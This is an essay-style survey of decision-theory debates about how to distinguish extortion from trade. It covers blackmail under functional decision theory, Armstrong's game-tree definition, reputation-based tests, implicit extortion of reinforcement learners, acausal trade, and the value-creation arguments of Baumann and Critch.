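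In 2022 a commenter answered that a functional agent would pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand was small enough. Schwarz agreed that it might, but pointed out that the theory still recommends refusing to pay $1 to some very reliable blackmailer. He is right, but if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must threaten fewer than about one refuser in a million. If the victim initially saw even a 1 percent chance that she threatened everybody, a policy of refusing would cost at least $10,000 on average, and the functional agent would pay. Refusing may seem absurd partly because no real victim could be so sure of a blackmailer's methods.

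Schwarz does not claim to have refuted the theory. He considers it insane to refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider it irrational to pay, but he thinks neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to results, and Schwarz replies that the answer depends on whose results one counts. An extorter with 99 percent accuracy who makes the standard demand would threaten 990 out of 1,000 payers, who lose 1,000 each, and 10 out of 1,000 refusers, who lose 10,000 each. Over the whole population, refusers lose less on average (100 each, against 990 for payers), but among those who receive a threat, payers lose less.

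Schwarz prefers the second comparison. He would judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Yudkowsky and Soares take into account how likely an agent is to face a problem, but only for what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. For instance, if someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of Fiona would, Fiona always loses, even though the rule mentions only actions. Schwarz suspects that the notion is tailored to their theory. A causal theorist could just as well call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome depends on a box's contents, which the agent can no longer affect.

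Schwarz also objects to how the theory describes refusal. The theory counts refusing as good because it makes blackmail less likely, so the agent evaluates refusal mostly by looking at worlds where nobody demands anything. Schwarz argues that, in ordinary English, if the agent were to refuse, somebody would have to be demanding something. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar complaint by comparing their agent with a causal agent in a deterministic world. Only one of the causal agent's possible acts can really happen, yet it does well to imagine the others. They think it is no more deluded for an agent to imagine its decision procedure giving a different output. This defends the use of impossible worlds, but it doesn't explain why a victim who has received a blackmail letter should give weight to worlds without one.

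Schwarz would make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants. A causal agent that is proud enough will refuse to pay because it would rather suffer than give in, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. In the standard case, where refusing loses 10,000 and paying loses 1,000, the agent would have to value defying the extorter at more than 9,000. The commenter from 2022 complained that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy. Pride is also less discriminating than a calculation over policies, because a proud agent may refuse an extorter who threatens everyone regardless of how they will respond, and so suffer the harm without having prevented the threat.

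Schwarz's own example of functional agents doing worse is someone who knows that having children would make their life miserable, but has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having children. The example has the same structure as Parfit's desert, with existence in place of the lift. The commenter from 2022 denied that the two choices could be the same, because the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way the child's does. Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that the child has reason to believe they were the same. He was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see the theory properly applied first.

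### Whether the letter is already settled

*Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* makes a related objection to mechanical blackmail. Its author accepts that a policy of refusing reduces the number of letters, but argues that the problem begins after the letter has arrived, when the worlds without a letter have not happened. The agent should therefore treat the letter as part of its logical past, taking it as settled before reasoning about what to do. Refusing may benefit other versions of the agent, but it only makes the one holding the letter poorer.

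One reply was that this confuses order in time with order of dependence. The letter came before the agent's decision, but the blackmailer sent it because of what the agent was going to decide. On this view, the letter is an effect of the decision procedure's output.

Another commenter defended refusal without appealing to any such dependence. Someone who might be blackmailed in the future can make the threat very unlikely by committing now to refuse. Breaking the commitment if a letter came would be better still, but a person who would do that has not really committed, and the blackmailer will notice. Refusing after the letter arrives therefore carries out a choice already made. The commenter acknowledged that functional decision theorists would put it differently, since in their view the agent is still free to pay and chooses not to. The post's author was not persuaded, because a real person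 whose commitment fails to prevent the threat is then stuck with a decision that is bad for them. This defence also gives little reason to refuse to an agent that never thought about blackmail until the letter came.

Others tried to show that the victim can't be sure the letter is real. A forum member called dxu, whom a reader quoted to Schwarz, argued that the person facing the demand might exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's forecast. Someone who refuses is probably hypothetical, because the blackmailer rarely threatens real people who refuse. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice. The victim has better grounds for doubt if the blackmailer forecasts by running a detailed simulation. But a commenter on *quantum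 suicide decision theory and the multiverse* pointed out that a simulated victim might not care what happens to the real one, and that rationality doesn't require it to.

The most useful reply was that the right choice depends on what the objection assumes about the blackmailer. The agent should refuse if a policy of never paying would have prevented the threat, but the case for refusing disappears if we assume the letter arrives whatever the agent's policy is. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, an agent committed to refusing can't be holding a letter. Several commenters concluded that it then makes no sense to ask whether the agent should pay, since it either will pay or is not in this situation. If the predictor is imperfect, the question makes sense, and the answer depends on the error rate.

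One critic of the post agreed that an updateless agent may have to treat some things as part of its logical past, and that this might turn out to be a serious problem for the theory. But the critic thought a blackmail letter was a poor example. If an agent always took such letters as settled, other parties could work out which facts it treats this way and arrange them to their own advantage. In the termite case, the agent can safely take the infestation as settled, because no policy of its own would have changed it, but if it does the same with the letter, it gives the sender a reason to write.

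## Whether a reputation for paying helps or hurts (late 2010s)

Extorters and traders who can predict how others will act both use those predictions to choose whom to approach. In the late 2010s, some forum members proposed telling the two apart by asking whether an agent does better when others expect it to pay or to refuse. They offered this test as an alternative to a definition by Armstrong that relied on a default.

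### Armstrong's game tree

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong describes extortion as a game of at most three moves. The extorter either leaves things as they are, which is the default, or makes a threat. The victim of a threat then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or backs down. With the standard demand of 1,000, a harm of 10,000 and a cost of 50 to the extorter for inflicting it, the payoffs are:

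| Outcome | Extorter | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| The victim surrenders | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| The victim resists and the extorter carries out the threat | −50 | −10,000 |
| The victim resists and the extorter backs down | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong requires surrender to be the extorter's best outcome, since otherwise the threat would have no point. The victim must prefer the default to surrendering, and the extorter must prefer both the default and backing down to carrying out the threat. To count as extortion, the threat must also leave the victim worse off than the default if carried out. The figures above meet all these conditions. The extorter also needs some way to commit itself, because once the victim has resisted, inflicting the harm costs the extorter 50 and brings in nothing. A victim who expects the extorter to reconsider at that point has no reason to pay.

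Armstrong added the last condition because he thinks trade negotiations are also full of threats. With every offer, each side implies that it will walk away if the other refuses. Whether that counts as extortion depends on the default. Suppose a seller values a lamp at £9 and usually sells it for £15. A buyer who values it at £20 says he will leave unless he can have it for £10. If the default is no sale, the seller gains £1 by giving in and loses nothing by refusing, so this is ordinary bargaining. If the default is the usual sale, which earns her £6, she ends up £5 worse off if she gives in and £6 worse off if he leaves. The buyer would gain £5 from the usual sale, £10 if she gives in and nothing if he leaves. All of Armstrong's conditions then hold, so the buyer's haggling counts as extortion.

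Armstrong thinks this is why extortion is hard to identify in real life. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were approaching the blockade, the default was arguably nuclear war, and hardly anything either side did could make matters worse. When a company wants to cut pay, the union may say the default is the company's long-standing policy of paying decently, and the managers may reply that the default is for the company to make a profit. If the two sides reach a partial understanding, it is unclear whether this becomes the default for the next round.

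Negotiators also try to change what counts as the default. One may say that he is happy with the terms but can't promise how his army will behave once it arrives, or that his president is crazy and needs some concession. He presents himself as asking for help with an existing danger. In another of Armstrong's examples, two people who will both die unless they trade food for water can hardly treat their deaths as the default, since neither would ever let that happen.

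Armstrong concludes that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations once they know what it is. He doesn't claim that the result will be fair. Under some defaults, many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion. His conclusion is reasonable for people who share customs and will deal with one another again. But two parties who never interact can't settle on a default together, and an extorter can always favour one that makes its demand look like an offer.

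### What others expect the agent to do

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking at the target's reputation instead. The target is better off being known to refuse if the case is extortion, and being known to be willing to deal if it is trade. One reply was that this counterfactual is just a kind of default. The commenter didn't mind calling it that, but thought the word draws attention to norms, which seemed the wrong place to start. The comparison that matters is between different ways the agent might behave, or different beliefs others might hold about its behaviour.

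The same test came up below *Implicit extortion* (2018), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes extorters who never announce a demand. They harm the target whenever it fails to do what they want, until it learns to comply. Christiano was mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In his example, a manipulator repeatedly asks such a program for $100, and spends $500 to cause it $150 of trouble each time it doesn't pay. Once the program has learned to pay, it refuses only when experimenting. If it experiments one time in ten, then over ten requests the manipulator collects $900, spends $500 and keeps $400. The program loses $1,050, though each payment costs it less than a refusal would. The manipulator would have had no reason to start if it had known the program would never learn to pay.

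Christiano points out that even a causal agent has a reason to refuse if manipulators go by past behaviour, because paying then leads to more demands. The expectations in the test can therefore come from an agent's record or from a prediction about an agent with no record.

One of Christiano's readers still saw a problem in distinguishing extortion from other forms of trade. The reply was that the distinction seemed fairly clear, because an agent is worse off if others expect it to pay extorters and better off if they expect it to pay trading partners. The respondent was willing to use this as a definition, but allowed that there might be better ones and that the boundary is a bit blurry.

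SilasBarta, who compared the targets of blackmail to addicts, had made much the same point in 2010. He thought that blackmail and trade differ only in what one wants the other party to do. When victims cooperate, blackmailers put more effort into digging up dirt or kidnapping relatives, and when customers cooperate, traders put more effort into acquiring things those customers may want. People therefore want traders to seek them out and blackmailers to stay away, and he thought the distinction came from this preference rather than from any baseline. Kingreaper, another participant in that discussion, said that if an agent commits to accepting only extremely favourable terms, both the trader and the blackmailer will find someone else, which leaves the agent worse off without the trader but better off without the blackmailer.

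In terms of expected utility, a demand is extortion if

E(U | others expect the agent to pay) < E(U | others expect the agent to refuse),

and trade if the inequality runs the other way, assuming that the agent then does what they expect. The first and last columns of figures below give the two sides of this comparison for the standard cases. The middle column is for an agent that surprises a fallible predictor by refusing.

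| Case | Others expect refusal, and the agent refuses | Others expect payment, but the agent refuses | Others expect payment, and the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | 0 | +5,000 | +4,950 |
| Acausal trade | 0 | +150 | +100 |
| Extortion | 0 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Threat made to everyone | −10,000 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The test gives the intended answer in all three standard cases. In the mugging and the trade, the agent benefits from the expectation that it will pay, then gives up 50 on average by paying. In the extortion, the expectation exposes the agent to a loss of 10,000, and paying recovers 9,000 of it. In the last row, the extorter threatens everyone without predicting anything, so the expectation has no effect. Paying still saves 9,000, and the inequality would misleadingly count the demand as trade, even though the agent gains only from paying, not from its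 reputation for paying.

### A hamburger, a lock and a latte

An objector below Christiano's post did not find the distinction clear at all, since nobody ever pays without expecting to be better off than by not paying. The objector listed three demands and asked which kind each was:

- Pay $5, or you won't get this hamburger.
- Pay $60, or I'll put a lock on your storage unit so that you can't get in.
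- Tip every day, or your latte might be made with a little less care.

The objector also thought the same reasoning applied to carrying an umbrella, because rain can be described as a threat to soak anyone who doesn't carry one. The reply was that people make threats because they expect them to change someone's behaviour, whereas rain falls regardless of who would respond by carrying an umbrella. If getting wet is a loss of 20 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5, carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whatever one's reputation. An extorter who threatens everyone is like the rain in this respect. The commenter on Armstrong's post, who wanted nobody to make threats, likewise wanted to be able to pay an attacker to hit less hard if the attacker was going to hit them anyway.

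Telling the two apart may take more information than the agent has. Christiano imagines a manipulator who runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product. The company may be unable to tell this apart from a backlash by customers who dislike changes. Changing the product sparingly is sensible if the backlash comes from customers, and doesn't invite more backlash, but if it comes from a manipulator, the company's caution is the reason for the campaigns.

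The hamburger is the easiest of the three demands to classify. It is trade, because a cook who expects payment leaves a customer who values the hamburger at $8 better off by $3, while a cook who expects none doesn't make it. Refusing to deal can be more serious when the other side has nowhere else to go. In the discussion of Armstrong's later *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, someone asked about a monopolistic buyer who deals only with suppliers that offer cut-rate prices. The reply was that this resembles extortion, since a small supplier that can't sell to the only buyer will go out of business. By the test, it depends on how the buyer treats suppliers it expects to hold firm. A reputation for accepting less hurts a supplier if the buyer would otherwise pay it a normal price, but keeps it in business if the buyer would otherwise let it fail.

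The threat to lock the storage unit could come from a stranger with a padlock or, in exactly the same words, from the building's owner collecting rent. If the stranger leaves alone anyone he expects to refuse, a reputation for paying costs $60 and brings nothing, so his threat is extortion. The objector doesn't specify who is making the threat, so the test can't yet classify the demand.

### Whose expectations count

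The owner's case remains ambiguous even with all the facts. Suppose a month's use of the unit is worth $100 to the tenant, and the owner asks for $60 rent after handing it over. Fitting a lock is a nuisance, so the owner does it only if he expects it to make the tenant pay. A tenant he expects to pay ends up with $40. If the owner learns only after letting the unit that the tenant never pays, he doesn't fit the lock, and the tenant keeps the full $100. Among owners who have already let their units, then, a reputation for paying hurts, and the demand is extortion. If owners know a tenant's reputation before they let anything, a tenant who never pays gets no unit and ends up with $0, so a reputation for paying helps, and the demand is trade.

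If an owner learns of the reputation in advance with probability k, a refuser gets 100(1 − k) on average and a payer gets 40, so refusing is better only if k is below 0.6. Measuring reputation only among people already asking for money leaves out the owners who turned the tenant away. An agent that measured it this way would also refuse to pay Parfit's driver once in town, and so would die in the desert for the same reason that the tenant can't find storage.

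With the latte, the answer can change with the range of counterparties even if each one's behaviour is fixed. Suppose some baristas take extra care for customers they expect to tip, which is worth $2 to a customer who tips $1. Others serve a normal latte to anyone they are sure will never tip, but serve careless ones to everybody else until they get their dollar. Compared with a normal latte, a customer with a reputation for tipping gains $1 from each barista of the first kind and loses $1 to each of the second. If seven in ten are of the first kind, the reputation is worth

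0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = $0.40

per latte, so tipping looks like trade. Measured only among the other three in ten, it looks like extortion. A customer who could tell the baristas apart, and was known to be able to, would tip only the first kind and gain $0.70. If the first kind made up less than half, a customer who couldn't tell them apart would do best by never tipping anyone.

Whether a reputation for paying helps also depends on which demands it covers. The commenter on Armstrong's post wanted people to offer trades, but did not want them to commit to taking 90 percent of the gains. Suppose a seller can produce something worth 1,000 to the agent at no cost, and asks the highest price he thinks the agent will accept. If he expects the agent to refuse every price, the agent gains nothing. If he expects it to accept prices up to 900, it gains 100, so a reputation for paying is better than a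 reputation for refusing every price. But if he expects it to refuse only prices above 500, it gains 500, so a reputation for paying prices above 500 as well costs it 400.

These examples suggest using a narrow class of demands and a wide class of people. The agent should consider each kind of demand it can distinguish separately, because it may be able to pay one seller and refuse another, or accept 500 and refuse 900. For each kind, it should count everyone who acts on an expectation about its response, including owners who never rent it a unit. This doesn't remove the difficulty, since the agent may fail to notice a difference, or others may not realise that it can. Someone in the discussion of Armstrong's post asked whether decision theory would ever reach a single conclusion, or whether an agent must accept a tension between limiting its losses to extortion and maximising its gains from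 trade. The customer who can't distinguish the baristas faces this tension.

People other than the target may also be watching. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. If nobody else is involved and Alice expects Bob to refuse, she does better to leave him alone, since carrying out the threat would only lose her $500. But if ruining Bob would persuade one other person to pay her $1,000, pressing the button earns her $500. Bob's reputation for refusing may then make him a useful example. In the discussion of Armstrong's later post, a participant was asked who the audience is when a blackmailer releases nude photographs. The participant named the other people whose photographs the blackmailer holds, who now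 have more reason to pay than to make a fuss.

So whether refusing protects Bob depends on what Alice expects everyone who might hear of it to do. If she expects them all to refuse no matter what happens to him, ruining him is again a waste of $500. His own reputation can't create that expectation unless the others' choices are tied to his, as they may be if they reason the same way.

Extorters may also change what they respond to. In the 2010 discussion, a participant named benelliott suggested refusing blackmail only from those who can model the agent accurately, but he saw that this gives blackmailers a motive to seem less intelligent than they are. They could also adopt a rule of threatening people without considering whether they will pay, so that refusing would no longer deter them. If we count only blackmailers who already follow such a rule, paying is better. But some of them may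 have adopted the rule because they expected targets to reason this way, and a reputation for paying them would produce more of them. The wide class therefore has to include everyone who is deciding whether to become this kind of blackmailer.

### Whether the test only restates the decision

An agent that takes all these expectations into account has already mostly compared its policies. In 2010 Will Sawin suggested that people refuse blackmail because they want to encourage others to bargain with them and discourage blackmail. Nesov objected that this doesn't explain what "blackmail" means. He thought it expressed, at most, the hypothesis that calling something blackmail is "a trivial restating of the decision" rather than identifying a property of the situation.

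The charge is hard to answer when the other party predicts perfectly. A perfect predictor expects payment exactly when the agent's policy is to pay, so the inequality compares the value of a policy of paying with the value of a policy of refusing. The agent can't use the fact that a demand is extortion as a reason to refuse, because it can recognise extortion only by finding that refusing is the better policy.

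Sawin thought that reducing a problem to one people already know how to state is useful when the reduction isn't obvious. He called a policy workable if following it leads the other party, through observation or accurate prediction, to model the agent as following it, and worth having if being modeled this way makes the agent better off. On this account, refusing blackmail is a policy that often works among humans, and blackmail as a category has no deeper importance in decision theory. Nesov was not satisfied with Sawin's approach of asking what would happen if the agent changed one action and everything else stayed constant. The other party's action may depend on the agent's, so the agent can't simply hold it fixed.

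The test does at least specify which counterfactual the agent should consider, namely what would have happened if the other party had expected a refusal. The commenter on Armstrong's post insisted that the agent should not ask what would have happened if the other party had decided against extorting or trading. Suppose an extorter threatens everyone. The agent would have lost nothing if he had decided against it, so an agent that considers that counterfactual might conclude that it should refuse. If it asks instead what would have happened had he expected a refusal, it finds that the threat would still have come, and it pays. Armstrong's tree lacks this advantage, because the same extorter meets every condition and the agent doesn't learn whether resistance would have prevented the threat.

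With a fallible predictor, a demand can be extortion by this test even when paying is the better policy. An extorter who is right about 90 percent of targets leaves alone anyone he expects to refuse, so his demand counts as extortion. But paying costs the agent 900 on average, while refusing costs 1,000. The agent would like a reputation for refusing, but refusing is too unreliable a way to get one. The test is not circular in this case, because "extortion" doesn't just mean a demand the agent should refuse. For the same reason, the test no longer settles what the agent should do.

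Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether an agent needs concepts like "agent" and "extortion". One thought an agent should not treat other agents as special, since they are made of atoms like everything else, and blamed implicit extortion on a poor decision theory, a lack of foresight and a failure to recognise the consequences of giving in. Another agreed that functional decision theory is simpler in principle, but pointed out that humans find these concepts very useful and that the theory may never be practical to compute outside toy problems. An agent that cannot do the full calculation could benefit from knowing roughly how people treat known refusers, even if the calculation would make that knowledge unnecessary. A tenant can ask what happened to others who ignored a lock, but an agent that only models a distant extorter has no such cases to look up and must work out how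 the extorter would treat a refuser.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky's remark that an agent gains by being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not by being able to respond to threats. He reasons that a rational agent can always behave like a rock, so it should do at least as well as one, except against someone who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. Behaving like a rock is good advice against extorters who would leave a rock alone, but not against one who threatens everyone.

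## Creating value and destroying value (late 2010s to 2023)

An agent that behaves like a rock gets no offers of trade, so it misses exchanges in which each party gives up something the other values more. Several writers have therefore tried to distinguish trade from extortion by asking whether an interaction creates, transfers or destroys value.

### How two parties trade without meeting

In the standard trade, each party can spend 100 to produce something worth 300 to the other. Nothing passes between their worlds, so each party must care about what happens in a world it can never reach. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes one civilisation that values animal welfare and another that values beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips in its own world, and the second gives some animals happy lives in its own. Extortion could work the same way.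 The second civilisation might threaten to make animals suffer in its own world unless the first makes paperclips.

Armstrong's *“Fully” acausal trade* uses the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, either in the next room or in the next universe. He had devised a simple way to break acausal trade, but it works only on copies in separate universes. A commenter thought that copies in neighbouring rooms would mostly be thinking about their later dealings, so their cooperation would hardly be acausal. Without a trade, copies in separate universes do what they would have done if they had never thought of each other.

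Each party has to predict a choice that depends on a prediction of its own choice. In the usual story they do this by simulation, so the first party simulates the second, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks that proofs are cheaper and avoid the regress. He relies on a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both parties produce, and suppose each follows this rule: "produce if I can prove that a proof of x would make x true." The reasoning then runs as follows:

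1. If x is true, then "a proof of x would make x true" holds trivially. So anyone who could prove x could also prove that conditional.
2. Proving the conditional is what triggers both parties' rules. A proof of x would therefore lead both to produce, which makes x true.
3. Step 2 has now proved the conditional. Both rules apply, and both parties produce.

A reviewer of Critch's post doubted that this is the right model, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the argument far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Another reader expected some simulation to still be worthwhile, since a party can cut the regress short by replacing the inner simulation with a stand-in.

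The parties' predictions need not be perfect, whatever method they use. Suppose each party is right with probability q and produces only if it expects the other to. With the two worlds weighted equally, producing is worth −50 + 150q and refusing is worth 150(1 − q), so producing is better if q is above two thirds. If predictions are perfect but a suitable partner may exist only with probability e, producing is worth −50 + 150e, so e must be above one third for producing to be worthwhile. When partners are scarce, the remaining ones gain less from producing, so they also produce less.

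### Insurers and protection rackets

A successful trade leaves both parties better off than if they had had no dealings. In the standard case, each gains 100 in expectation. If the target of the standard extortion pays, it loses 1,000 and the extorter gains 1,000, so the payment only transfers value. If the target refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the target loses 10,000 and the extorter loses 50. This suggests classifying a demand as part of a trade if both sides expect to gain compared with no dealings, and as extortion if one side can gain only at the other's expense.

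A commenter on Armstrong's game tree defended something like this test, arguing for looking at the whole interaction instead of just the moment when someone offers relief for a price. A trader offers to improve a bad situation that people are already in, while an extorter makes an acceptable situation bad and then sells relief. The trader's customer is glad they met, but the extorter's target wishes the extorter had never turned up. Extorters must put effort into making the world worse, because they have nothing to sell until they have created a problem.

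The commenter's example was insurance. An insurer may describe a house fire vividly to sell a policy, but it doesn't create the danger of fire. A protection racket has to burn some buildings, or at least become credibly able to. Suppose a householder would pay up to 1,500 to be rid of a fire risk that will cost an insurer 1,000 on average. At a premium of 1,200, the householder gains 300 and the insurer 200. Suppose instead that a racketeer demands 1,000 from each of twenty shops and burns down one that refuses, at a cost of 10,000 to its owner and 50 to himself. The other nineteen pay. He gains 18,950 and the shopkeepers lose 29,000, for a combined loss of 10,050.

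Others found the contrast less clear. One pointed out that the Mafia provided some real services, and that governments with fire brigades lock up people who don't pay their taxes. Another thought the commenter had the causes backwards in blaming the harm on tolerance of extortion. In this person's view, the problem is that some people are able and willing to do harm, and the demand for money is incidental. This fits someone who would burn the shop anyway, but the racketeer loses 50 by burning it and would have no reason to do so without the prospect of payment.

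### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In his example of Alice and Bob, where she demands $1,000 and can press a button that ruins him, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
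| Bob pays | 11,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Alice presses the button | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |

Compared with no dealings, payment creates no surplus, because Alice's gain of 1,000 is Bob's loss. Compared with the carried-out threat, payment leaves Alice 1,500 better off and Bob 9,000 better off, a surplus of 10,500. Alice even seems generous by this measure, since she is asking for only a seventh of the surplus. If they split it equally, Bob would pay 4,750.

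The "surplus" from avoiding a threat grows as the parties become able to do more harm. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to use it in reply, carrying out Alice's threat in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. The "surplus" therefore rises to $13,500, although neither button has produced anything. Bob's button does help him, because it lowers what he would pay under an equal split to $4,250.

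Like Armstrong, Baumann uses a default to decide which comparison is right, though he considers the notion vague. He suggests defining it as what each party would do when simply maximising their own utility. For Alice, that normally means not pressing the button. But if ruining Bob would frighten someone else into paying, she may do better to press it. Bob's ruin then becomes the default, and her demand for $1,000 counts as a mutually beneficial trade. Using a baseline in which Alice and Bob have no dealings avoids this result, provided that the baseline also rules out making an example of Bob to others.

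Extortion can destroy value even if nobody carries out a threat. Baumann expects potential victims to prepare long before anyone threatens them, for example by building counterthreats, forming alliances, or holding their wealth in forms that are useless to an extorter. People who expect to trade also prepare, but to make the trade easier.

### A transfer that the agent should accept

The counterfactual mugging fits this test badly. If Omega values money as much as the agent does, it gains 100 on tails and loses 10,000 on heads, so it loses 4,950 on average, the same amount the agent gains. The last row of the table below adds an extorter who demands an heirloom worth 1,000 to its owner and 3,000 to him.

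| Policy of paying, compared with no dealings | Payer | Other party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal trade | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Counterfactual mugging | +4,950 | −4,950 | 0 |
| Extortion for money | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |
| Extortion for the heirloom | −1,000 | +3,000 | +2,000 |

An agent that looked at the total would treat the mugging like ordinary extortion and hand over the heirloom. If it required both sides to gain, it would keep the heirloom but refuse Omega. Only the payer's ex ante gain gives the intended answer in every row. The surplus helps explain why a trader makes an offer, but the payer doesn't need to know it.

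Once the other party's gain no longer counts, the test is the same as comparing a policy of paying with a world in which the parties never dealt with each other. It therefore shares that criterion's weakness of wrongly leading the target to refuse an extorter who threatens everyone.

Baumann also considers judging a whole practice by its effect on the average person. In some countries the law punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. This is technically extortion if an egoist would walk past by default, yet most people have reason to support it. Suppose the rescuer loses 10, the person in danger gains 1,000, and everyone is equally likely to be either. Obeying the law is then worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 495 to each person on average. The rescuer is in much the same position as an agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging, losing a little under a policy that would have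 gained it far more if the coin had landed heads. Baumann notes that one could also call such a law a trade, which shows how blurred the distinction can be.

### Third-class carriages

Sometimes a seller destroys value and still leaves everyone better off than if there had been no sale. Nineteenth-century railways, for example, could make third-class travel unpleasant so that passengers who could afford more would pay for a better carriage. A passage on The Victorian Web objects that it is better for one rich miser to travel third class than for twenty passengers to suffer needlessly in the hope of driving two of them into more expensive seats. However, the writer did not join the general outcry against inferior third-class accommodation.

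The French engineer Jules Dupuit studied railway fares in the same century. As von Ende, in *The Engineering Connection*, explains, he showed that charging two prices can be profitable when any single price would lose money, and that it can increase what passengers gain from travelling. Consider a train with ten rich passengers and twenty poor ones, where roofs cost the company nothing:

| | Value of a covered seat | Value of an open seat |
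|---|---|---|
| Rich passenger | 8 | 2 |
| Poor passenger | 3 | 2.5 |

Suppose the train costs 100 to run. If the company covers every seat and charges everyone the same fare, it can collect at most 90. If it leaves the roof off third class and charges 7 for a covered seat and 2 for an open one, it collects 110. Compared with having no train, each rich passenger is 1 better off and each poor passenger is 0.5 better off. If third class had a roof, the rich would ride there too, and the train would stop running. Leaving the roof off is deliberate damage, but it makes possible a service that benefits everyone.

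If the train costs only 80, the company could cover every seat, charge 3, and make a profit of 10. Leaving off the roof and charging two fares raises the profit to 30. Compared with the covered train, the rich lose 40 in total, the poor gain 10 from the lower fare, and 10 of value is lost. Rich passengers who were certain to refuse any fare above 3 would now do better, because the company would have no reason to leave the roof off. If the train cost 100, the same refusal would leave them without a train. The passengers see the same fares and the same open carriage in both cases, so they would need to know the company's costs to tell whether they should refuse.

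### Strikes, boycotts and brinkmanship

Strikers and boycotters threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose a worker produces 500 a week for a firm, earns 300, and could earn 280 elsewhere. The worker threatens to strike unless the wage rises to 350. At that wage the firm still gains 150 and the worker 70 compared with never having dealt with each other, so the demand passes the test. Compared with the existing wage, the demand only moves 50 from the firm to the worker. A strike destroys value while it lasts, but it can take from the firm only what the firm gains from the work, unless stopping causes further damage. Similarly, customers who boycott a shop can take away the profit it makes from them, but to leave it worse off than if they had never dealt with it, they would have to do more, such as blocking the door.

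Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. An extorter demands something and threatens to hurt the target. In brinkmanship, someone demands better terms and threatens to wreck a deal that both sides want. Both may be willing to carry out the threat at a loss to themselves. Armstrong thinks the difference lies in how other people react. An extorter with twenty targets may hope that one resists, since ruining that one frightens the other nineteen into complying. A negotiator with twenty potential partners who wrecks a deal with one gets no such benefit, because the other nineteen can take their business elsewhere and will offer fewer and worse deals. A policy of rejecting unfair terms is therefore easier to maintain than a policy of resisting extortion.

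The result also depends on how many parties there are on each side:

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | No clear best conduct, as between the superpowers in the Cold War | Extortion works and is hard to resist |
| Many threateners | The target should resist, as governments do with terrorists | Hard to predict, with several stable outcomes |

When there is only one party on each side, as with two superpowers, Armstrong considers extortion and brinkmanship essentially the same, because neither party can leave the contest. In the other three cases, where at least one side has several parties, he expects brinkmanship to fail, at least while people broadly agree on what is fair.

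In the discussion, he gave figures for the case of a dominant buyer such as Walmart, which he thought closer to extortion. Suppose it costs the buyer $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier can sell for less than $10. After an investigation, one supplier offers $10.50. The buyer refuses and publicises the refusal, although replacing the supplier will cost at least $11. It loses at least 50 cents to build a reputation for toughness. By the surplus test this looks like brinkmanship, since refusing to buy leaves the supplier with no sale. But if the supplier has already built a factory for this buyer, the buyer can leave it worse off than if they had never dealt, just by walking away.

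Armstrong sets acausal cases aside. If the other nineteen targets can work out what the extorter would do, the extorter doesn't have to ruin anyone to convince them. It must still be willing to carry out its threats, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many targets it expects will give in.

### A norm among distant agents

Critch thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two particular parties. A civilisation would do better to work out what many distant civilisations value, and better still to work out which norms they would all accept. These norms might include embargoes on certain kinds of trade. He expects norms about respecting boundaries to be common, such as getting a civilisation's consent before interfering in its surroundings. Any reflective being can recognise a boundary like a skin, a fence or a border, and can guess that others recognise it too.

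He doesn't discuss extortion by name, but another forum participant suggested that distant agents may share a norm against it, because it moves away from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A carried-out threat does this, since it leaves Alice with 9,500 and Bob with nothing when both could have more. A successful threat doesn't have to, because when Bob pays, they still have 20,000 between them and no alternative is better for both. The argument therefore also depends on extortion wasting something, either through threats that fail or through the resources spent making and resisting them.

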